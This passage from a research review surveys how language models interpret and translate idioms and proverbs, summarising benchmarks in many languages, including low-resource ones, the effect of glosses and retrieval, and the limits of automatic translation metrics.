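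Language models have no separate encoder, but they must also combine the words of an idiom somewhere. They process text in a stack of layers, and components called attention heads carry information between words. *Anatomy of an Idiom* (2025) traced how Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, processes eight common English idioms. The model combined the words of each idiom in its first three layers. Some attention heads helped process several of the idioms, but the model represented each idiom in its own way, and the researchers found no general signal that marks a phrase as an idiom. If larger models work similarly, they learn idioms largely one at a time, and knowing many idioms gives them only limited help in recognizing an unfamiliar one.

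Models may differ in which layers hold information about idioms. *Do LLMs differentiate linguistic traits internally?* (2026) tested whether a simple classifier could tell idiomatic sentences from ordinary ones using only a model's internal numbers. With Llama 3.2 1B, the classifier did poorly on the early layers and well on the middle and late ones. With Gemma 3 1B, it did best on the earliest layers and worse on later ones. A classifier's success shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it when it translates.

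Experiments that alter a model's internal numbers come closer to showing causes, but *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (2025) warns that such alterations can push a model into states that never occur in normal use. The models in the Gemma and Llama studies were also far smaller than those most people translate with. For now, tests of what models know and write are better evidence about translation.

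### Memory and guesswork

A model could know an idiom's meaning from having seen it many times, or it could work the meaning out from the words and the context. *Memorization or Reasoning?* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2025) tried to separate these explanations using 64,660 idioms in English, German, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Turkish. Each model had to pick an idiom's meaning from five options. The researchers asked every question three times with the options in a different order, and counted it as correct only if the model was right all three times.

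To find out which idioms a model had memorised, researchers removed the last word of each idiom and asked the model to supply it. A model that completes "every cloud has a silver" with "lining" was probably trained on text containing the phrase. The table shows the percentage of meanings that two models identified correctly.

| Language | GPT-4o, memorised idioms | GPT-4o, other idioms | Qwen2.5-32B, memorised idioms | Qwen2.5-32B, other idioms |
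|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 96.4 | 90.4 | 93.4 | 77.6 |
| German | 92.2 | 85.6 | 83.0 | 70.1 |
| Chinese | 93.4 | 80.0 | 92.1 | 87.8 |
| Korean | 83.3 | 72.9 | 62.2 | 51.2 |
| Arabic | 81.0 | 73.9 | 78.9 | 66.7 |
| Turkish | 85.9 | 72.4 | 54.4 | 44.4 |

Both models did better on memorised idioms in every language. But they also identified the meanings of many idioms they had not memorised, far more than the roughly 1% that random guessing would produce under the three-trial rule. Some of this success must come from something other than remembering the exact phrase.

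A model can also remember the wording of an idiom without knowing its meaning well enough to translate it. Cohere's Aya Expanse 32B completed 93% of the Chinese idioms, compared with 78% for Qwen2.5-32B. Yet Aya identified only 75% of the Chinese meanings across the whole dataset, while Qwen identified 93%.

Models seem to work out the meanings of some idioms from their words. The researchers gave each model the meaning of every idiom and asked it to rate, from 1 to 5, how easily someone could infer that meaning from the words. GPT-4o's ratings averaged 2.69 for the English idioms it had identified correctly and 2.09 for those it had got wrong. The same pattern held for every model and language. However, the ratings came from the models being tested, and a model may rate an idiom higher because it has seen it often.

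Example sentences helped all the models, with the largest gains in Korean and Turkish. Telling Qwen2.5-32B to think step by step improved its answers in Korean and Turkish but made them worse in the other four languages. QwQ-32B, a version trained to reason, did better than Qwen2.5-32B in all six languages when it used its reasoning mode. This suggests newer reasoning models may be better at working out unfamiliar idioms, although choosing between five given meanings is easier than producing one unaided.

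Kim and colleagues also gave models the meanings of idioms in a translation task. They took Korean and Turkish idioms that Qwen2.5-32B and Aya Expanse 32B had got wrong in all three trials, and had the models translate sentences containing them into English. The models did better with meanings from the dataset, which native speakers had checked, than with meanings written by GPT-4o. GPT-4o also scored the translations, using the correct meanings it was given.

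### Supplying the meaning

*G-IdiomAlign*, the 2026 benchmark that asks models for an equivalent idiom in another language, tests each model with and without an English gloss (a short, plain statement of the idiom's meaning) from Wiktionary. For example, the gloss for a Chinese idiom about keeping one's mouth "like a bottle" might be "to keep one's mouth shut". The prompt presents the phrase as an idiom, so the model does not have to recognise it. There is no surrounding sentence, so the model does not have to choose between a figurative and a literal reading.

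Two of the researchers' collaborators independently sorted answers from Qwen3-8B, a small Alibaba model. They agreed closely, scoring 0.81 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, and settled their disagreements by discussion. The table leaves out 11 unusable answers from each set of 200.

| Answer from Qwen3-8B | Without a gloss | With a gloss |
|---|---|---|
| Correct idiom | 53 | 123 |
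| Literal translation | 60 | 6 |
| Right meaning, but not an idiom | 40 | 30 |
| Wrong meaning, but not a literal translation | 36 | 30 |

The model often translated word for word even when the phrase was labelled as an idiom in the prompt, but it almost stopped doing so when given a gloss. Most of this model's literal translations therefore came from a failure to recall the meaning. The gloss reduced the other errors much less. The model still gave a wrong meaning in 30 cases, even with the right one in the prompt, and in another 30 it conveyed the meaning without finding an idiom.

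The benchmark also tested larger models, with a program comparing each answer to the listed idiom. Across 72 combinations of source and target language, the share of answers that closely matched rose by 4 to 8 percentage points when models had a gloss. Gemini 2.5 Pro's share rose from 20% to 27%. These figures understate how well the models did, because the program rejects many acceptable answers. For a Chinese idiom paired with "build character", Claude Haiku 4.5 answered "cultivate one's moral character". The researchers accepted this answer, but its similarity score was well below the threshold for a match.

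### The pull of the literal wording

A second test in *G-IdiomAlign* measures how often models choose a literal translation when the correct idiom is also an option. The options in each question are the correct idiom, a word-for-word translation, an unrelated idiom that shares a word with the literal version, and an idiom with the opposite meaning. The table shows the percentage of all questions on which each of four models chose the literal translation. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-8B were in their reasoning modes.

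| Model | Into Chinese | Into English | Into other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18 | 25 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18 | 24 | 38 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24 | 28 | 46 |
| Qwen3-8B | 39 | 42 | 53 |

All four models chose the literal option most often when translating into languages other than Chinese and English, namely German, Spanish, Finnish, French, Japanese, Polish and Portuguese. The researchers describe this as a stronger literality bias in low-resource languages, but that label does not fit these languages. Joshi and colleagues, for example, put Japanese in their best-resourced class. The dataset also contains Arabic, Korean, Thai and Vietnamese, but it had too few matched idioms in these languages to include them in the main tests. The result shows that models do worse outside the two languages they handle best, but not how strong the bias is in a language such as Zulu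 or Cherokee.

The test also undervalues some of the literal options. One Chinese idiom describes a person who can "kill without blinking an eye". The test marks that phrase as wrong and "fish-blooded" as right, but many English readers would understand the literal version more easily. Another language model, Qwen-Max, wrote the incorrect options. The researchers checked 200 questions by hand and found that all the options were of the intended type in 163.

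### Separating the meaning from the wording

The Persian study tested a combined method in which a language model replaced the idiom with plain words in the original language, and Google Translate then translated the plain sentence. Splitting the work this way helps to show where each system fails. The researchers compared this method with a simple request to translate, and with a two-stage prompt in which the language model did both jobs.

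There were 200 test sentences in each direction. The table shows the percentage of idioms translated correctly, as judged by GPT-4o.

| Direction and model | Simple request | Two-stage prompt | Combined with Google Translate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Persian, GPT-3.5 | 63.5 | 72.0 | 79.0 |
| English to Persian, Qwen2.5-72B | 66.0 | 74.0 | 88.0 |
| English to Persian, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.0 | 92.5 | 92.0 |
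| Persian to English, GPT-3.5 | 36.0 | 30.0 | 25.0 |
| Persian to English, Qwen2.5-72B | 35.0 | 35.5 | 30.0 |
| Persian to English, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68.0 | 75.0 | 61.0 |

Google Translate on its own scored 52% when translating into Persian and 21% into English. Qwen2.5-72B evidently interpreted many English idioms correctly but wrote poor Persian, sometimes mixing in Chinese characters. Using Google Translate to produce the Persian solved much of that problem. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained almost nothing from this because it could already write good Persian.

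From Persian into English, the main problem was interpreting the idiom. GPT-3.5 often translated the idiom without the rest of its sentence, which made its interpretations worse. Its score fell when it had to explain an idiom it had not learned, and Google Translate could not recover a meaning that GPT-3.5 had lost. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had learned more Persian idioms and kept using the rest of the sentence, so the two-stage prompt helped it.

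Prompts can also help a model identify idioms. Cohere's Command R+ often missed Persian idioms when researchers asked only for a translation. Its score rose from 55.5% to 60.5% when they asked it to identify the idiom first and kept each step in the same conversation. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Urdu Idioms* (2025) similarly concludes that a model must identify an idiom accurately before it can translate it well. Just telling GPT-3.5 to avoid word-for-word translation raised its Persian-to-English score from 36% to 43%, which suggests that it had learned some idioms' meanings but did not use them by default.

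These scores are reasonable for comparing methods but less certain as rates of accuracy. Three native Persian speakers judged a sample of the translations from GPT-3.5, Google Translate and the two combined. GPT-4o agreed with them on 76% of idioms translated into Persian and 71% of those translated into English, while the human judges agreed with one another on 81% and 73%. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

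### Supplying the wording

Some researchers give the model a suitable idiom in the target language so that it does not have to find the wording itself. *Don't Take it Literally!* (Nguyen and Kordjamshidi, 2025) does this for Vietnamese and English, using a collection of 5,000 idiom pairs. In one Vietnamese sentence, a mother warns her son not to "run with a lantern in front of a car". When GPT-4o mini translated the sentence unaided, it kept the lantern and the car. With the researchers' prompt, it wrote "Don't put the cart before the horse".

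The prompt contained equivalent idioms, sample translations and a list of topics. Five undergraduates compared the results for 100 sentences containing idioms. They favoured the full prompt's output in 82% of cases for translations into Vietnamese and 83% for those into English. The figures were 40% and 50% for GPT-4o mini without help, and 23% and 24% for an older specialised system. The percentages for each language add up to more than 100, so the students could apparently favour more than one translation of a sentence.

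The idiom pairs were the part of the prompt that helped most with idiomatic sentences. Removing them lowered the COMET score for those sentences by 8.4 points from 52.9 when translating into Vietnamese, and by 6.7 points from 51.2 when translating into English. Removing the topics made almost no difference. Equivalents written by GPT-4o mini were much less useful than those from the collection, and into Vietnamese they lowered the COMET score for idiomatic sentences from 44.9 to 41.3. Asking a model to explain an idiom before translating it therefore cannot replace knowledge the model lacks.

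An equivalent idiom supplies both meaning and wording, so this experiment cannot separate their effects. The experiment also depends on finding the right equivalent. Donthi and colleagues tested two ways to find one: searching a database for an idiom in the target language with a similar English gloss, and asking GPT-4o to suggest an idiom. Volunteers fluent in the languages then scored the translations from 1 to 3.

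| Direction and translating model | Idiom from the database | Idiom suggested by GPT-4o | No idiom supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese, GPT-3.5 | 2.15 | 2.18 | 2.25 |
| English to Chinese, GPT-4o | 2.41 | 2.18 | 2.36 |
| Chinese to English, GPT-3.5 | 2.43 | 2.14 | 2.52 |
| Chinese to English, GPT-4o | 2.76 | 2.33 | 2.62 |

The database helped GPT-4o slightly and made GPT-3.5 slightly worse. GPT-4o's own suggestions lowered the scores in all four comparisons. For Hindi to English, the volunteers rated GPT-4o's unaided translations a little above those that used the database. The researchers had nobody to judge the Urdu translations.

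The database had a match for 262 of the 500 English sentences and only 114 of the 500 Chinese ones. For the rest, the model received just the meaning. Some matches were also wrong. The search paired "blind as a bat" with a Chinese idiom about lacking foresight, because both glosses mention poor vision. An idiom that is nearly right can mislead a reader more than a plain paraphrase, since it reads as if the author had chosen it.

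### Deciding when to look something up

A translation system that looks up every phrase will collect many explanations it does not need, and some will be misleading. In *Retrieve What Helps, Only When It Helps*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to decide when to consult IdiomKB, a collection of idiom explanations written by GPT-3.5.

The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different actions and training strengthens those that earn higher scores. The model produced several translations of each sentence, some with a lookup and some without, and the score combined COMET with a language model's rating. (*A Rising Tide Lifts All Boats* (2026) also used automatic scores to train models on Chinese and Hindi idioms.) At first, the model's search queries were so poor that it would have learned never to look anything up, so the researchers first trained it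 on examples in which a lookup had led to a good translation.

From Chinese to English, the trained model looked up an explanation for 31% of sentences, and its error score was 21% better than that of a version trained to look something up every time. From English to Chinese, it looked up an explanation for 77% of sentences, and its error score was 17% better. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, assigned these scores without human judges. Claude also rated about 95% of the retrieved explanations as correct and useful, so the search itself was rarely the problem. The gain apparently came from skipping the lookup when the model could already translate the sentence.

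Claude Sonnet 4.6 needed far less help as the translator. The researchers trained a separate model to decide when Claude should receive an explanation, and it selected only 2% of sentences into English and 10% into Chinese. Claude's idiom score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.758 to 0.763 into English and from 0.812 to 0.814 into Chinese. Claude judged its own translations, so differences this small mean little.

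Explanations written by GPT-3.5 in 2023 unsurprisingly gave a model from 2026 little new information. The test also covered only Chinese and English, which have more written material about idioms than most languages. A note can still help a very strong model if it supplies information the model lacks or would otherwise miss, as Zamaraeva and colleagues' notes on Soviet film lines did.

### What a gloss leaves unrepaired

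A gloss mainly helps when a model cannot recall an idiom's meaning. It also removes the need to recognise the idiom, but only because researchers in the experiments had already picked out the idiom or chosen sentences that they knew contained one. Without that help, a system will not look up an idiom it has not recognised.

A gloss also cannot show which meaning the writer intended. Rezaeimanesh and colleagues point out that "keep at bay" means "control" when a doctor is talking about an infection, but "keep away" when campers use a fire against wolves. *G-IdiomAlign* avoids this problem by leaving out idioms with more than one listed meaning. None of the gloss experiments measured how often a gloss leads a model to translate a literal phrase figuratively, such as translating "kick the bucket" as "die" when a man has kicked a real bucket and spilled the milk.

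Finally, a correct meaning does not guarantee good wording. A gloss such as "to die" does not show that "kick the bucket" is informal and slightly comic, so a model that follows it closely may produce an accurate translation that loses the tone. Supplying an equivalent idiom can restore the tone, but only if the target language has a suitable one and someone who knows both languages has checked the match.

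## How much worse are models in low-resource languages?

The gap depends on the model and the task. When models choose an idiom's figurative meaning from four options, the strongest ones do almost as well in low-resource languages as in Chinese, Japanese and Russian, but a smaller open model is about 20 percentage points less accurate in the low-resource languages. The gap is wider when models must explain a proverb in their own words. It is hard to say how much worse the translations are, because most studies of these languages test whether a model understands an expression, and very few have people judge its translations.

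### Idioms in 18 languages

The broadest test of idioms is MIDI, a dataset introduced in *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (Almheiri, Elbouardi and colleagues, June 2026). Native speakers of 18 languages and dialects collected 2,278 common idioms. For each idiom, they wrote a sentence that uses it figuratively and, where possible, another that uses the same words literally. They also revised machine-written drafts of short dialogues that use the idioms in the same two ways. The sentences and dialogues together provide 8,378 contexts.

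The model reads a phrase in one context and chooses its meaning from four options: the figurative meaning, the literal meaning and a wrong version of each. For example, one Yoruba idiom translates as "fish or crab?" and figuratively means "is it positive or negative?", but in a dialogue about dinner it has its literal meaning.

The researchers sorted the languages into three tiers:

- high-resource: Chinese, Japanese and Russian
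- medium-resource: Indonesian, Vietnamese and Emirati Arabic
- low-resource: Javanese, Kannada, Kazakh, Minangkabau, Persian, Sundanese, Tamil, Telugu, Yoruba, and the Egyptian, Moroccan and Syrian dialects of Arabic

The average for each tier is misleading. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 69% in the high-resource languages, 90% in the middle tier and 74% in the low-resource languages, which makes it look better at Yoruba and Kazakh idioms than at Chinese ones. The main reason is that models do much worse on literal uses, and the tiers contain different shares of them. Literal uses make up 50% of the questions in the high tier, 33% in the middle tier and 46% in the low tier, and the Vietnamese questions include none.

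With the middle tier's mix of questions, Gemini would have scored about 79% in the high-resource languages, which removes almost half of the difference between those two tiers. The rest comes from the literal questions, which were much easier for Gemini in the middle tier. The table therefore separates the two uses, showing the percentage of correct answers for each. Random guessing would give 25%.

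| Model and use of the idiom | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, figurative | 98.6 | 99.2 | 94.8 |
| GPT-5.2, figurative | 97.0 | 97.2 | 86.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B, figurative | 96.9 | 96.2 | 76.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, literal | 40.2 | 72.1 | 52.9 |
| GPT-5.2, literal | 35.2 | 76.8 | 58.9 |
| Gemma-3 27B, literal | 43.8 | 71.7 | 53.3 |

On figurative uses, all three models do worst in the low-resource languages. Gemini 2.5 Pro's error rate more than triples, from 1.4% to 5.2%, and the error rate of Gemma-3 27B, an open model from Google, rises from 3% to almost 24%. These figures are for systems from 2025, and Google and OpenAI have since released newer models.

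Scores also vary widely among low-resource languages. Across all questions, Gemma-3 scored 81% in Kannada but 24% in Yoruba, which is no better than guessing. Yoruba should have been one of the easier languages for Gemma-3, since only a quarter of the Yoruba questions involve literal uses. On the same Yoruba questions, GPT-5.2 scored 52% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80%.

### When the words mean what they say

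The results on literal uses are poor because the model reads a figurative meaning into words meant literally, which is the reverse of literality bias. All three models did worst on literal uses in the high-resource languages, so this problem is not specific to low-resource ones.

To look for a cause, Almheiri and colleagues gave models idioms without context and asked them to choose between the figurative and literal meanings, both of which were correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the figurative meaning 90% of the time, GPT-5.2 77%, and Mixtral 8×7B, an older open model, 49%. In the main test, Mixtral scored highest on literal uses, at 64%, but only 51% on figurative ones. Models that can interpret many idioms seem to default to the figurative meaning.

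Some of the difficulty may come from the questions. Asking what a phrase means invites a dictionary definition. The annotators also wrote the answer options to fit the dialogues, so in some languages, especially Japanese, the literal option does not quite match the literal sentence. This may also partly explain why models scored higher on dialogues than on sentences.

Even so, native speakers outscored the models. Speakers of nine of the languages answered questions about a random 10% of the idioms and got 94% right. On the same questions, the best commercial model for each language averaged 81%, and the best open model averaged 72%. Gemini 2.5 Pro almost matched the speakers on figurative uses (95% against 97%) but scored much lower on literal ones (59% against 89%). Most languages had only about ten idioms in this comparison, so the results for any one language are rough.

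This weakness might affect translation less than the scores suggest, because a model can usually translate a literal phrase correctly word for word, without identifying which meaning the writer intended. MIDI does not test translation, so it cannot show how often models mistranslate such sentences.

### Missing knowledge or poor reasoning?

A model might fail on a low-resource idiom because it never learned the meaning or because it cannot use the context. MIDI includes two tests that help separate these causes. In the recall test, the model had to pick the figurative meaning without context. In the other test, it received the context and the meaning in English.

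| Model | Recall, high-resource | Recall, low-resource | Meaning supplied, high-resource | Meaning supplied, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.8 | 92.5 | 98.9 | 97.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.8 | 84.0 | 98.2 | 95.6 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 96.4 | 67.3 | 97.5 | 91.2 |

When given the idiom's meaning, Gemma-3's gap between the tiers shrank from 29 points to 6, and GPT-5.2's from 14 to 3. Not knowing the meaning therefore explains most of the gap on figurative uses. Supplying the meaning nearly reveals the answer, but the model still had to match an English definition to answer options in the idiom's own language. Some of the remaining errors probably come from trouble reading that language. Context without the meaning helped less, raising Gemma-3's score in the low-resource languages from 67% to 76% and Gemini's from 93% to 95%.

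The researchers also tried activation steering, which changes a model's internal numbers while it answers. They calculated the average difference between those numbers on prompts that call for reasoning and prompts that call for recall, then shifted the numbers slightly towards one or the other. This raised accuracy by less than one percentage point on average in two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B. Low-resource languages gained the most, and shifting towards recall helped slightly more than shifting towards reasoning.

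These gains are too small to be of much practical use, and some may be due to chance, because the researchers picked the model's best layer separately for each language and task. The worst layer lowered accuracy by 0.9 points on average.

The steering experiment also casts doubt on MIDI's main results for small models. Before any steering, Llama 3.1 8B answered 97% of the Vietnamese dialogue questions correctly, but it scored 23% on Vietnamese in the main test. A difference that large must come from how the researchers ran the two tests, not from the model's ability to interpret Vietnamese idioms. In Yoruba, however, the model did little better than guessing in both tests.

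### Proverbs by region and dialect

Multiple-choice questions show whether a model can recognise a meaning, and *WISDOM* (Chafik, Lamsiyah and colleagues, November 2026) also tests whether it can produce one. The team collected 39,838 proverbs in 30 languages and regional varieties, more than half of them varieties of Arabic. Native speakers explained each proverb's lesson in English without repeating its imagery and assigned the proverb to one of 20 categories, such as "Luck & Chance". Where they could, they also linked it to an English proverb with the same lesson.

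Seven models had to explain proverbs in English, choose their categories and supply an equivalent proverb in another language. Native speakers scored the explanations from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted these scores to a scale from 0 to 1. Gemini 3 Flash did best with 0.79, followed by GPT-5.4 with 0.70, DeepSeek V4 Flash with 0.64 and Claude Haiku 4.5 with 0.55. The other three, open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, scored between 0.24 and 0.31.

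The regional results below are averages over all seven models. The small models lower these averages, so the differences between regions are more informative than the scores. BLEU measures how much a model's wording overlaps with the listed proverb, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Region or variety | Explanation, scored by people | Correct category | Equivalent proverb, BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe and USA | 0.67 | 35% | 5.8 |
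| Classical and Modern Standard Arabic | 0.63 | 31% | 1.8 |
| Levantine Arabic | 0.46 | 18% | 2.8 |
| Arabic of the Arabian Peninsula | 0.42 | 20% | 3.6 |
| North African Arabic | 0.41 | 21% | 1.7 |
| South and East Asia | 0.31 | 18% | 3.8 |

Models explained proverbs in Modern Standard Arabic much better than those in most dialects. Their explanations of Egyptian proverbs scored 0.65, slightly higher than for Modern Standard Arabic, but Moroccan proverbs scored 0.34, Emirati ones 0.27 and Mauritanian ones 0.22. In Europe, Luxembourgish scored 0.43 and Italian 0.77. People judged only about ten proverbs per variety, so small differences mean little.

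The average for South and East Asia combines Mandarin, at 0.67, with Hindi at 0.17 and Kashmiri at 0.10. A low score for Kashmiri is plausible, but Hindi's is more surprising because the language has hundreds of millions of speakers and a great deal of digital text. WISDOM contains exactly 747 proverbs each for Hindi and Kashmiri, and in both languages models chose the right category only 6% to 7% of the time, barely better than guessing. A fault in this part of the dataset could explain these results. The people who scored the explanations also saw the official explanation, so an error in it could have lowered the scores they gave too.

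The category test is hard for people too. A second annotator categorised 100 proverbs in each of nine varieties and agreed with the first on 56% of them. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, matched the official category 35% of the time.

Finding an equivalent proverb was harder still, and no model gave the exact equivalent listed more than 1.4% of the time. This figure greatly understates what the models can do, because a proverb can have several good equivalents. For a Mandarin proverb about not accepting a reward one has not earned, the listed French equivalent was *On n'a rien pour rien* ("you get nothing for nothing"). Gemini 3 Flash wrote *On n'a rien sans rien*, which differs by one word, and Chafik and colleagues present it as a success. GPT-5.4 wrote *Tout salaire mérite travail* ("every wage deserves work"), which is not a real French proverb.

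### Recognising a meaning and explaining it

The sharpest contrast between recognising and explaining comes from Igbo, which roughly 30 million people speak in southern Nigeria. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues, October 2026) presents 296 questions on six areas of Igbo life, including proverbs, funerals and food. Each question has a multiple-choice version and one that the model must answer in two to four sentences.

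On the same 59 questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the right option 97% of the time but gave a fully correct explanation only 26% of the time. For GPT-4o mini, the figures were 87% and 2%. These results combine all six areas, not just proverbs. One native-speaking linguist judged all the explanations, and a second judge might have been more generous, but probably not by enough to close a gap of 70 points or more.

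The multiple-choice version may have been too easy. One proverb is about sharing resources first among the extended family and then within the nuclear family. A wrong option is that everyone must get an equal individual portion "to promote absolute egalitarianism". A model could reject that option because it doesn't sound like a proverb, which requires no knowledge of Igbo families.

In *To What Extent Do Large Language Models Understand Bangla Idioms?*, Akter, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) collected 10,822 idioms in Bangla, also called Bengali, and tested models on a sample of 1,000. One idiom calls a person who is seldom seen "the moon of the new moon night". Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the correct meaning most often, 76% of the time. When more than one option could be right, it scored 55%. The wrong options were the meanings of other idioms drawn at random, so a model with only a vague idea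 of the meaning could often rule them out.

Akter and colleagues also asked models to rewrite sentences without changing their meaning. Three native speakers scored the rewrites from 0 to 2, where 1 meant partly correct or too literal.

| Model | Correct meaning chosen | Rewritten sentence, out of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76% | 1.38 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 74% | 0.92 |
| Kimi K2 | 71% | 1.44 |
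| Phi-4-mini | 29% | 1.15 |

Llama 4 Scout chose the right meaning far more often than Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, but rewrote sentences less well. Each rewriting score is an average over only 50 sentences, but the results suggest that a multiple-choice score is a poor guide to how well a model can use an idiom's meaning in a sentence. Models also had trouble finding the idiom. When asked to copy it out of a sentence, even the best model, Kimi K2, had a word overlap of only 48% with the correct phrase after seeing five examples.

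Models did worse on a separate Bengali benchmark. *When Words Don't Mean What They Say* (Sakhawat, Parveen and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models, and none identified more than 50% of figurative meanings, while people identified 83%. The two benchmarks use different idioms and questions, so neither benchmark's scores can be taken as the general rate at which models understand Bengali idioms.

### Translating into and out of a language

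Understanding an idiom is only part of translating it. In the Persian study by Rezaeimanesh and colleagues, the main difficulty in translating from Persian into English was interpreting the idiom, while from English into Persian it was finding natural wording.

Results differ on whether translating into or out of English is harder. ChatGPT did better into English in the Croatian test by Gašparović and colleagues, but the models in the Persian study did better out of English. Both studies used different idioms for each direction, so the idioms may account for some of the difference.

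Most of the evidence on Urdu idioms concerns translation into English. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Urdu Idioms* covers this direction, with examples such as "a cumin seed in a camel's mouth", which means much the same as "a drop in the ocean". Raters gave the literal English version 4 out of 5 for fluency and 1 out of 5 for accuracy. *Be My Cheese?* covers translation from English into languages including Urdu, Swahili and Afrikaans, but it tested only four idioms.

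Models seem to read some languages better than they write them. MIDI's annotators had to rewrite nearly all of GPT-5's draft dialogues in Emirati Arabic, Yoruba and Minangkabau. Yet GPT-5.2, a later version, answered 87% of the Emirati Arabic questions correctly. Someone who tested only its comprehension could easily overestimate how well it translates into that dialect.

Finding enough examples is a problem too. *Proverbs Run in Pairs* (2025) looked for proverbs in conversations and had people check both the usage and the translation. This left 1,540 usable examples from English into German, but only 42 from English into Bengali and 8 from Bengali into English. The researchers dropped both Bengali directions from that part of their experiments.

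Evidence on idiom translation is scarcest for African languages. *ProverbEval* (2024) uses proverbs to test understanding in four Ethiopian languages. The larger human-judged studies of translation use general text. For *AFRIDOC-MT* (2025), native speakers judged translations of health and technology documents into five African languages by older models such as GPT-3.5. To save money, the researchers left translations into English out of the human evaluation, because they considered automatic scores already reliable in that direction. That may be true for health documents, but nobody has shown it for proverbs.

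Results for one African language may not apply to another. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026), which also used general text, Gemini performed best for Fongbe, a language of Benin, while Claude and GPT-4o performed best for Hausa.

Two smaller projects come closer to idioms. *Artificial Intelligence Use in Translating Nigerian Slang* (Raji-Ellams, 2025) compared five AI systems with professional translators on 31 slang expressions. The professionals did better, and the differences were largest in how well the translations suited the situation and the culture. *Evaluating Large Language Models and Neural Machine Translation Models* (Olusanya, 2026), a conference poster presented in July 2026, covers Yoruba idiomatic expressions. No study seems to have had native speakers judge idiom translations both into and out of Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa or Swahili.

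### Why the gap exists

**Scarce text** is the explanation with the most support, since most of the gap in MIDI disappeared when models received the meaning. But the amount of text in existence cannot be the whole explanation, because Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80% on the same Yoruba questions where Gemma-3 did no better than guessing. Google built both models, and the larger one evidently learned far more from the Yoruba text available to it, so a model's size and the choice of training data must also matter.

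**Spelling.** Urdu provides the cleanest test of how spelling affects translation. Its speakers use a Perso-Arabic script in formal writing but often type messages in Roman letters, with no standard spelling. The Urdu study gave models the same 2,000 sentences in both scripts, so only the script and spelling differed. The table shows COMET scores for translation into English.

| System | Perso-Arabic script | Roman letters |
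|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Google Translate | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| NLLB-200 3.3B | 0.63 | 0.41 |

Roman spelling made the two specialised systems' translations much worse but made little difference to the best language model's COMET score. The effect may be larger in real messages. GPT-5 drafted the Roman versions and native speakers corrected them to look natural, but people typing quickly probably spell less consistently.

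The Arabic results in WISDOM suggest that dialect matters, but they do not isolate its effect, because the standard and dialect proverbs are different proverbs from different sources. The Syrian ones, for example, come from a book of folk expressions from a single region, so many speakers of standard Arabic might not know them either. WISDOM also extracted the Moroccan and Jordanian proverbs with text-recognition software, which can introduce errors. A fairer test would put the same proverb into standard Arabic and several dialects.

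Dialect, non-standard spelling and scarce data often occur together. In *Human–LLM Benchmarks for Bangla Dialect Translation*, Mahjabin, Ruhan and colleagues list scarce data, non-standard spelling and idioms among the difficulties of translating health questions for speakers of Sylheti and Chittagonian, two dialects of Bangladesh.

A model trained on text may never encounter proverbs that people pass on mainly by speaking. This is plausible, but the datasets can hardly test it. Most of the proverbs in WISDOM come from books and websites, and WISDOM does not compare results on these with results on proverbs collected from speech. Recordings could help, but only if software can transcribe them. *ÒWE-Voice* (2026) tested speech recognisers on spoken Yoruba proverbs, counting errors in both words and tones, and concluded that current systems miss cultural nuances.

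The Igbo study compared models' explanations in English and Igbo to test whether they knew more about Igbo culture than they could express in Igbo. For six of the eight models, the knowledge scores hardly changed between the two languages. The Igbo questions mostly made the answers less fluent, and the two smallest models often produced nothing coherent. Even in English, the judge classed 93% of the answers as mainly invented. These models lacked cultural knowledge as well as the ability to write Igbo.

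Gemini 2.0 Flash was the exception. Its knowledge score rose from 0.24 out of 2 in English to 0.78 when both the instructions and the question were in Igbo. It may have learned some facts from Igbo text that it does not retrieve when asked in English. But training on African languages does not guarantee such knowledge. AfriqueQwen 14B, a model built for those languages, scored about as low on knowledge as GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B.

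## Do automatic scores reward good idiom translations?

Many programs that score translations without a human judge give a literal translation of an idiom a higher score than an idiomatic one. A few newer and larger programs mostly avoid this bias, at least for translation from English into widely written languages. The best language models, when prompted to score translations, also agree with human raters more closely than most specialised programs do. The scores matter outside research too, because developers use them to train translation models and translation companies increasingly use them in daily work.

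### How the scores work

| Kind of score | What the program receives | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | Translation and reference translation | BLEU, chrF |
| Learned metric | Source, translation and reference translation | COMET, MetricX |
| Quality estimation | Source and translation only | CometKiwi, MetricX-QE |
| LLM judge | Source, translation and written instructions | GEMBA |

BLEU and chrF measure how much of a translation's wording also appears in a reference translation, without taking meaning into account. BLEU counts matching sequences of one to four words. chrF counts matching sequences of up to six characters, so a word that differs from the reference only in its ending still gets partial credit.

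A learned metric such as COMET is a neural network trained on human ratings of translations to predict how people would rate other translations. COMET scores quality, so higher is better, while MetricX scores error from 0 (best) to 25.

Quality estimation works the same way but without a reference. This makes it useful in practice, since someone who already had a good translation would not need another. It also makes idioms harder to score, because the program has no reference to show what the idiom means and can rely only on what it learned in training.

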